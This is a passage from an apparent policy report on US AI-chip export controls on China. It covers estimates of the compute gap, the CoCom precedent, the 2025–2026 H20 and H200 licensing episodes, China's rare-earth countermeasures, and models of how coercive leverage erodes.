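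The value of a few months' lead depends on what people do with it. A software company that gets a powerful model four months before hostile hackers do can fix many of the flaws in its software in that time, but an air force that takes ten years to buy an aircraft gains almost nothing. CSIS describes strategists who expect a much larger gain, with the first country to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) dominating for a century. A short lead could be worth that much if AI systems take over AI research and each generation speeds up the next. Epoch's review calls this acceleration plausible but very uncertain, and notes that it may need ever larger training runs, in which case the side with more chips would gain most from it.

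Chatham House replies that countries benefit from AI mainly by using it widely, which does not always require the best model. On that view, a seven-month delay at the frontier does China little harm.

### What would have happened without the controls

The gap alone doesn't show what the controls achieved, because nobody can observe how large it would have been without them. Suppose the gap is small, with Chinese models seven months behind. The controls did nothing if the models would have been that far behind anyway, but they account for the whole gap if Chinese developers would otherwise have caught up.

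The formula for delay gives a rough estimate of the effect to expect. The United States has about seven times as much compute as China, which corresponds to a delay of four to ten months in the table. The measured average of seven months falls in the middle, although a range that wide would fit almost any result. If the controls had never existed and China had twice as much compute, the American advantage would be half as large and the delay would be 1.5 to 3.6 months shorter. The measured gap has moved between four and 14 months since 2023, so an effect of this size would be very hard to detect.

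Comparing the years before and after October 2022 does little to show the controls' effect, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the first controls and investment in AI changed everywhere. The controls also took effect gradually, and Chinese companies still use the H800s and H20s they bought before BIS restricted them. If the chip shortage slows Chinese developers, much of the effect may show only in models that would have needed the chips those developers could not buy in 2025 and 2026.

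A better study might compare Chinese developers that had stockpiled Nvidia chips with those that had not. But the companies keep their holdings secret, and the ones with the foresight or money to stockpile probably differ in other ways that affect their models.

Good evidence shows that China has much less compute than the United States and that Chinese developers feel the shortage. The shortage could plausibly have delayed their models by some months, but no measurement has yet shown that it did.

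### Training, users and weapons

The controls should affect training most in the long run, because that is where Huawei's chips are the weakest substitute for Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Huawei's difficulties to shift from a shortage of high-bandwidth memory toward how little computing its chips get from each gigabyte. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and Epoch expects this to fall to 11 times by 2028 as Chinese production grows. Over the same period, it expects the computing Nvidia gets from each gigabyte to rise from nearly three times Huawei's figure to nine times.

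A chip shortage may also limit how many users a rival can serve. Cunningham estimates that DeepSeek's paying customers use roughly 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, and that 16,000 Ascend chips could process 11 to 17 trillion with the smaller version of DeepSeek V4 but only 3.1 to 4.8 trillion with the larger one. DeepSeek can therefore serve its present customers despite the shortage, but perhaps not give all of them its best model. A commentator quoted in NDTV's *Chinese AI innovations like Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Max* thinks that serving millions of users reliably is now harder than building a capable model.

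This limit applies only to the servers that Chinese companies run. A business in Chicago that downloads Kimi K3 runs it on its own chips or an American cloud company's. Axios reports that American firms' use of open-weight models has risen sharply because the leading closed models cost so much, and that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for routine tasks. By publishing weights, Chinese developers let foreign users supply the compute, so the controls do little to limit their models' spread abroad.

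Military uses vary even more in how much compute they need. Gupta and Reddie describe Zhousidun, a Chinese-origin image dataset made for training a model to find radar and missile parts on American and allied destroyers. A developer can train such a model on a few ordinary graphics cards, so export controls can't prevent it, just as they can't prevent the small models in drones. Analysing huge volumes of intercepted messages or running thousands of AI agents against foreign networks takes far more compute, so a shortage could in principle limit them.

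Denying compute to a rival would probably affect its army last. A government can give projects it considers vital first claim on the country's chips, and even the low end of ChinaTalk's range is 1.8 million H100-equivalents. An export control that reduces the total therefore mostly takes chips from users with the lowest priority, who are more likely to be start-ups or universities than weapons laboratories. This is a problem for the policy because BIS justifies it partly by military uses, though a smaller civilian industry would eventually have less to offer the military too.

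### CoCom

The nearest historical precedent is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. From 1949 to 1994 the United States, most of its NATO allies and later Japan used it to agree on lists of technology to withhold from the Soviet bloc. It was not based on a treaty. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of CoCom's lessons for the controls on China, collects several estimates of CoCom's effect.

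Maurice Mountain, who ran the US Defense Department's export control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. The historian Philip Hanson concluded only that the embargo "probably" held back Soviet military technology. Mountain's figure measures the whole lead, and the controls caused only part of it. Today's gaps between AI models have the same weakness as a measure of how much export controls delay a rival.

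The Soviet Union got around many of the restrictions. By the early 1980s about a thousand KGB agents were working to steal foreign technology, and a senior CIA official said intelligence operations had obtained about 75 per cent of the militarily significant Western technology the Soviets had. The Defense Department used documents from a Soviet defector to calculate that this effort had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s to 4 to 6 years a decade later. The department had a motive to exaggerate the loss, but the figures suggest how much leaks can matter.

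CoCom's own members also weakened it. During the détente of the 1970s, they granted thousands of exceptions a year. Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviets advanced milling machines, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba had at first refused, but agreed after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment.

*Hard Then, Harder Now* attributes the Soviet lag largely to the Soviet economy. Factories had little reason to adopt new methods and few suppliers to help them. By the time engineers had copied a Western plant, Western firms were using newer methods. The managers of one chemical works made the British exporters rewrite an instruction to open a valve, specifying that the operator should use both hands and turn it three times.

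China is a much more capable target than the Soviet Union was. Its companies compete for customers, adopt foreign technology quickly and improve on it. It also trades heavily with the allies whose help Washington needs, and those allies feel less threatened by China than they did by the Soviets. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom, includes Russia and lets each member make its own licensing decisions. These differences suggest that controls will probably work less well than they did in the Cold War.

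The study gives less weight to how few companies now make the restricted goods. By the 1980s the Defense Department was trying to control personal computers that anyone could buy in ordinary shops, whereas only ASML makes EUV machines. CoCom's record is therefore a good guide to how smuggling and disputes among allies weaken controls, but it probably understates how well controls can work on the few inputs that have a single maker.

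### Lost sales and Chinese investment

Export controls also have unintended effects on American suppliers. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), by Matteo Crosignani and colleagues, compared American companies whose Chinese customers had been put under US export controls with similar companies. The suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5 per cent more than market movements would explain, a combined loss of roughly $130 billion. Their profits, bank loans and employment also fell, and they showed no sign of replacing Chinese customers with ones at home or in friendly countries. Many also stopped selling to Chinese customers that were not restricted.

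These results cover many industries and mostly predate the AI boom, so they may overstate the cost to makers of scarce AI chips. If Nvidia can sell every H100 it gets from TSMC to other buyers, it loses little when it can't sell them to China. But Nvidia had designed the H20 for China, and when the US restricted its export in April 2025, the company wrote off $4.5 billion that quarter, mainly for H20 stock and orders it could no longer use.

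The larger long-term risk for American firms is that Chinese customers fund the development of competitors. China's national chip investment fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. Supporters of the controls can fairly say that the fund began eight years before the 2022 chip rules, so Beijing wanted its own industry in any case. The fund's growth does not show how much the controls added.

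Private investment is easier to link to the controls, which removed foreign competitors from a fast-growing market. Shares in the memory maker CXMT rose nearly 500 per cent on their first day of trading in 2026, valuing the company at about 500 billion yuan. ByteDance then signed a $7 billion supply agreement with it. A worldwide memory shortage explains part of this enthusiasm, but Chinese companies that cannot legally import advanced HBM also have a strong reason to finance a supplier that might learn to make it.

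## Using chips as a bargaining threat, and the threats in return

The United States keeps most of its chip controls in place whatever China does, because they are meant to deny China the chips. To use chips for coercion, it would have to supply them whenever China complied. An official who thinks a chip is too dangerous for China to have cannot also offer it as a reward. The US government has tried both denial and coercion with two Nvidia chips, the H20 and the H200.

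### The H20 and H200 licences

When the US government restricted the H20 in April 2025, it told Nvidia that the chips might end up in Chinese supercomputers. China had just begun requiring export licenses for seven rare earths, and foreign carmakers soon ran short of magnets. In July the US government said it would license the H20. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, connected the decision to talks over magnets and said he wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. Agreeing to license the same chip it had restricted in April weakened the government's security argument and gave Beijing reason to think that pressure on minerals could change the chip rules.

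In August President Trump said the government would take 15 per cent of the revenue. Later that month Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the government had not published a regulation to put this into effect (Fortune, 2025). Such a regulation would have been awkward to draft, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 Act forbids fees for licence applications.

Nvidia thought it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s that quarter if "geopolitical" issues went away. It sold about $50 million worth, according to VectorShift, which summarises company earnings calls. Chinese officials had discouraged companies from buying the chip.

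The H200 has nearly seven times the H20's TPP. In December 2025, after meeting China's president, Xi Jinping, Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and BIS wrote the change into its licensing policy in January. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions, which include independent testing in the United States. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so they have to enter the United States for testing, and they incur a 25 per cent tariff when they do. Collecting its share as an import tariff lets the government avoid the constitutional ban on taxing exports.

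Washington then approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to licensing data from a House committee cited in HeadTopics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*. If they were all H200s, their computing power would equal almost a third of what ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies can use.

*US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that in July Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. Beijing let in the first batches in August. But most of each company's American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

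| Period | What Washington would license | What Nvidia sold to China |
|---|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | H20s, for 15 per cent of revenue | About $50 million |
| December 2025 to mid-July 2026 | Nearly 900,000 chips approved by May, including AMD's | Very few H200s delivered |
| August to October 2026 | H200s for ten approved companies | $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips |
| From November 2026 | No announced change to the H200 policy | No further shipments planned |

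The $2.4 billion figure comes from Kress, who announced on 17 November that Nvidia was no longer shipping these chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent (AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)). She was standing in for Jensen Huang, the chief executive, who had lobbied for the sales and resigned five days earlier. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November, with Trump's public approval (Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026)). Shipments had not visibly resumed by early December.

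About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November because Beijing had not approved large imports, according to two anonymous sources in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. At roughly $28,000 each, they would cost about $17 billion. That is hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion in Nvidia's accounts, which would buy about 86,000. Nvidia may not have recorded all of the chips as sales to China, intermediaries may own some, or the sources may be wrong. According to the same report, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, which fits better with a total of 86,000 than 600,000.

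Ten thousand H200s would still be useful, because at 40 per cent of full speed they could complete a training run of Kimi K3's estimated size in about 70 days.

### The case for selling weaker chips

Nvidia and some US officials want to sell China chips that are good but not the best. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Chinese companies will buy American chips if they can.
2. Each sale takes business from Huawei and keeps Chinese developers on Nvidia's software.
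3. Chinese chipmakers with fewer customers improve more slowly, so China goes on depending on a supplier that Washington can cut off.
4. This dependence is worth more to the United States than the chips are to Chinese AI.

Kessler defended the H200 decision along these lines, saying that sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Camba (2026), in *The Burn and the Choke*, adds that Chinese purchases help pay for Nvidia's next generation of chips, so China's efforts to cope with the controls widen the American lead.

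The first premise is true of Chinese companies but not of their government. Beijing has told firms to use Chinese processors for inference and has let in H200s mainly for training, where domestic chips are weakest. It can therefore admit American chips where they help most and reserve the rest of the market for Huawei, which defeats much of the second premise.

The money matters little at present. The $2.4 billion was about 2 per cent of the $108 billion in revenue that Nvidia had forecast for that quarter, and the forecast assumed no sales of AI processors for Chinese data centres. Huang has put the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year, which would be about 12 per cent of Nvidia's annual revenue at the forecast quarterly rate, though he has an incentive to give a high estimate.

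### The case for withholding them

Anthropic and many security analysts would keep the chips back. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued since early 2025 that well-enforced chip controls are the main thing that could stop China from matching American AI. This argument also has four parts:

1. Compute is what Chinese developers most lack.
2. They cannot soon get enough of it from Huawei or from smugglers.
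3. China will build its own chip industry whatever the United States sells.
4. More compute would help Chinese AI and the Chinese military by more than the sales are worth.

Chinese buyers provide good evidence for the first premise. CNA reports that by the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, roughly three times the price a year earlier. When BIS issued its November rule on rented chips, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

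The second premise is less well supported. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered more than three million Nvidia RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful but comply with the export rules, at a combined list price above $35 billion. These companies have the money and a legal way to buy compute, although the size of the order suggests they are short of it. A recent study also found numerical patterns in Chinese open-weight models that suggest training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States has never licensed for China.

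The Chinese government's conduct supports the third premise. It turned away large numbers of chips that Chinese companies wanted, so its drive for self-sufficiency no longer depends on the United States refusing to sell them. But it might never have become so determined without the earlier American refusals.

### What would settle the dispute

The two sides disagree most about whether an imported chip replaces a Chinese one or adds to it. Let r be the useful work a Chinese chip does compared with an H200, and d the number of Chinese chips that go unsold because of each H200 imported. Then

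gain in China's compute per H200 imported = 1 − d × r

Suppose a Chinese chip provides 40% as much compute as an H200 (r = 0.4). If an H200 displaces no Chinese chips (d = 0), China gains the H200's full compute. If it displaces one Chinese chip, China gains 60% of that compute. The gain falls to zero only when each H200 displaces 2.5 Chinese chips.

As long as Huawei cannot meet demand, it sells every chip it makes, so d is probably close to zero. Imports then add to China's compute and do little harm to its chipmakers beyond lowering the prices they can charge. If Chinese factories later have spare capacity, d will rise, and the case for selling chips to China will be stronger than it is now. Orders, prices and idle capacity at Chinese chipmakers would show which situation holds.

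Several other observations would help:

- Investors may put less money into Chinese chip companies when large imports arrive. If they do not, the third premise for selling is in trouble.
- Chinese developers may go on writing software for Nvidia's chips, or they may write it for Huawei's first. DeepSeek and Meituan have already trained or run large models on Chinese chips.
- Companies that received 10,000 H200s may pull ahead of those that received none. Beijing presumably favoured the strongest companies, so a fair comparison would have to allow for where each one started.

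The changes in American policy since 2025 have been poor natural experiments, because Beijing limited chip imports each time Washington allowed sales. Neither large-scale sales nor a complete cutoff has been properly tested.

Threatening to cut off chips has also worked poorly in bargaining, since the threat has little force over a government that already refuses most of them. Trump told Fox News in November that China might get Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the best, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. He had also reportedly put off tougher chip limits before meeting Xi, saying that one would not want to "insult China just before you get there". Delaying the limits to protect the meeting suggests that he was not trying to use them to coerce China.

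### China's controls on minerals

China has responded by restricting exports of minerals that American manufacturers need. It banned exports of several to the United States in December 2024, after the Biden administration widened its chip controls. In April 2025 it required licences to export seven rare earths, in response to Trump's tariffs. On 9 October, ten days after BIS extended its restrictions on listed companies to firms they own, China announced much broader controls. These would have covered even foreign-made goods containing very small amounts of Chinese rare earths, much like the American foreign direct product rule.

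Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in South Korea at the end of that month. China paused many of its measures for a year, and the United States paused the rule on affiliates. In November 2026 China extended its pauses by only two months.

| Chinese measure | What it restricts | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024, first clause | Dual-use goods for US military users or military uses | In force |
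| December 2024, second clause | Bans gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the US; tightens reviews of graphite | On hold until 27 January 2027 |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths, for all destinations | In force |
| October 2025 | More rare earths and related technology, some industrial diamonds, lithium battery technology | On hold until 10 January 2027 |

Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) specifies which clause of the 2024 notice is suspended. News reports are often less precise about the rare earths. The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* uses "new" to refer to the paused October controls. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA that exporters still need ordinary licences for these minerals even where a ban is suspended.

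China produced 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium in 2025, about 80 per cent of its natural graphite and 36 per cent of its mined antimony, according to US government estimates cited in The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. If American buyers relied on China in those proportions and s were 3, losing Chinese supply would multiply the cost of gallium by 10, graphite by about 2.2 and antimony by 1.25. The increases could be larger in the first months, when s is lower. Gallium is by far the strongest chokepoint of the three, although a country that buys only a little of it can afford it even at ten times the price.

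The mineral controls have worked better as coercion than the chip controls have. Car factories stopped within weeks of the April measures, and Washington soon allowed H20 sales again and lifted its restrictions on chip design software. In October, the threat alone helped win a pause in the affiliates rule. The United States could meet Beijing's demands while giving up little, which made it easier to concede. But China has only partly delivered its side. According to HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*, rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the 2025 escalation. That shortfall gives Washington less reason to concede again.

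China called the November 2026 rule on rented chips "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)). By this report's definitions, the rule is denial rather than coercion, because Washington named nothing China could do to have it lifted. Beijing's response was closer to coercion, since its Commerce Ministry promised countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A week later the ministry still extended the pause on the mineral ban, though one Chinese academic said Beijing "retains a re-escalation switch".

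China may be preparing other threats. From 29 December, Chinese companies will need licences to export certain robots, robot joints and related software, according to UA.News' *China to restrict exports of robots and components from December 29*. China cites national security as the reason. In 2025, a set of actuators for a humanoid robot cost about $22,000 from Chinese suppliers and $58,000 from others. Buyers can therefore get a substitute at about 2.6 times the price, so the restriction is more a nuisance than a chokepoint.

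### Chips and minerals compared

| | Advanced chips and the machines that make them | Rare earths and related minerals |
|---|---|---|
| Time to replace | EUV machines: 2030 at the earliest | Light rare earths: a few years; heavy ones: into the 2030s |
| Stockpiles | Chips already installed keep working for years | From several months to about a year of supply |
| Cost to the holder | Lost sales, small while other buyers take every chip | Higher prices for its own manufacturers; the end of the truce |

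The middle row explains much of what happened in 2025. If chip supplies stopped today, China's data centres would keep running and would fall behind only gradually, as competitors installed newer chips. A car factory, by contrast, needs more magnets for every car it builds and has to stop if it has no stocks. The US defence stockpile could sustain selected production for several months, and Hyundai and Kia hold about a year's supply, Camba reports. Mineral controls therefore suit a government that wants a concession within months, while chip controls are better for weakening a rival over several years.

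Using either can also hurt China. When a disruption interrupted shipments in August 2025, the benchmark Chinese price of neodymium-praseodymium, the main magnet material, rose by about 40 per cent, and China's own magnet makers had to pay it. Reimposing the rare-earth controls would also wreck the truce, an economist warns in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, and China would lose its relief from tariffs.

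### Will chip controls last longer?

Camba argues that rare-earth controls lose their force with use, while chip controls renew themselves. High mineral prices attract new suppliers, and governments support them. Australia, Canada, Norway and Japan are all building capacity that could reduce China's advantage by the early 2030s. The refining methods are decades old and were developed in the West. Separating heavy rare earths such as dysprosium and terbium is harder to copy, and Camba accepts that it will take longer.

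Camba also considers American controls more precise. A ban on rare earths hurts both buyers and Chinese manufacturers, whereas a performance threshold withholds one class of chip and leaves the rest on sale. His best point is that chips keep improving. A refinery only has to match today's Chinese purity, but a Chinese company that matches the H200 in 2028 will still be behind whatever Nvidia is selling by then.

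Camba considers adaptation on only one side, though. Scarcity has raised prices and attracted capital for Chinese chips and memory, with state help, just as it has for Western mines. He dates new mineral capacity to the early 2030s, close to the earliest date for a Chinese EUV machine. If both sides keep to their schedules, neither chokepoint will clearly outlast the other.

Events since January 2026 have also contradicted part of Camba's argument. He thought that China's lack of good substitutes and its weak economy would constrain its efforts to limit H200 purchases. Beijing accepted the shortage and kept most of the chips out, though the prices Chinese companies pay suggest he was right that this would be expensive.

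Chatham House raises a different objection, that Washington is inconsistent. Suppliers in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan have to plan around rules that keep changing, and the controls cannot last without those suppliers. Camba agrees that the controls depend on allies, but he treats their cooperation as something to maintain, while Chatham House thinks it is already weakening.

The durability of export controls also matters less in bargaining if the other side's controls do damage sooner. Chip controls could remain effective for a decade longer than mineral controls, yet the country imposing them could still lose each negotiation because a mineral cutoff would stop its car factories within weeks.

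### How leverage wears out

A buyer will pay for a second source if

chance of a cut-off × loss from a cut-off > cost of the second source

Suppose a manufacturer would lose $500 million in a stoppage and a backup supplier would cost $50 million. The backup is worth having once the chance of a cut-off passes 10 per cent. Before 2025, many companies would have put that chance far lower. Even a threat that nobody carries out raises the estimate for every company that reads about it, including those in countries that nobody has threatened.

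The effect is hard to undo. Once the company has built and paid for the backup plant, it will probably keep the plant running even if relations improve, so the government that made the threat permanently loses some of its leverage over that buyer. The first few backups reduce leverage the most, because it rises so steeply near full control.

Others have responded to both powers. The G7 countries are pooling mineral stocks and coordinating finance for new projects. Chatham House advises middle powers to spread their digital infrastructure among like-minded states, because they cannot be sure what the US will do next.

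Clayton and colleagues use this to argue for restraint. In their model, other countries first decide how much to rely on a dominant state, or hegemon. The hegemon then tells each country to accept its demands or lose access to what it supplies.

In an invented example, a country earns 100 if it uses the hegemon's system, 60 if it has developed its own, and 40 if it has neglected its own and then loses access. Once the country has joined, the hegemon can demand the difference between 100 and 40, which leaves the country with 40. A country that expects this builds its own system and earns 60, and the hegemon gets nothing. But if the hegemon can bind itself in advance to demand no more than 30, the country keeps at least 70 by joining, so it joins and both sides are better off.

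Clayton and his co-authors think that international institutions can keep other countries in a hegemon's network by setting rules that limit the hegemon. In the simplest version of their model, countries that expect unlimited coercion cut themselves off from the network completely. The researchers regard this as an extreme case and, in practice, expect countries only to drift in that direction.

The argument fits American relations with Malaysia, the Gulf states and Europe better than relations with China. Washington wants those countries to use American chips and models, so promising notice before any cut-off could gain it more in customers than it loses in leverage. It cannot make China the same promise about the best chips, because it does not want China to have them. It could have tried to make that promise for the H20 and H200, but it changed the terms four times in ten months. China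 has the same difficulty with minerals. Pausing its export controls for two months at a time lets it threaten to restore them in the next round of talks, but it also gives foreign magnet buyers another reason to finance refineries elsewhere.
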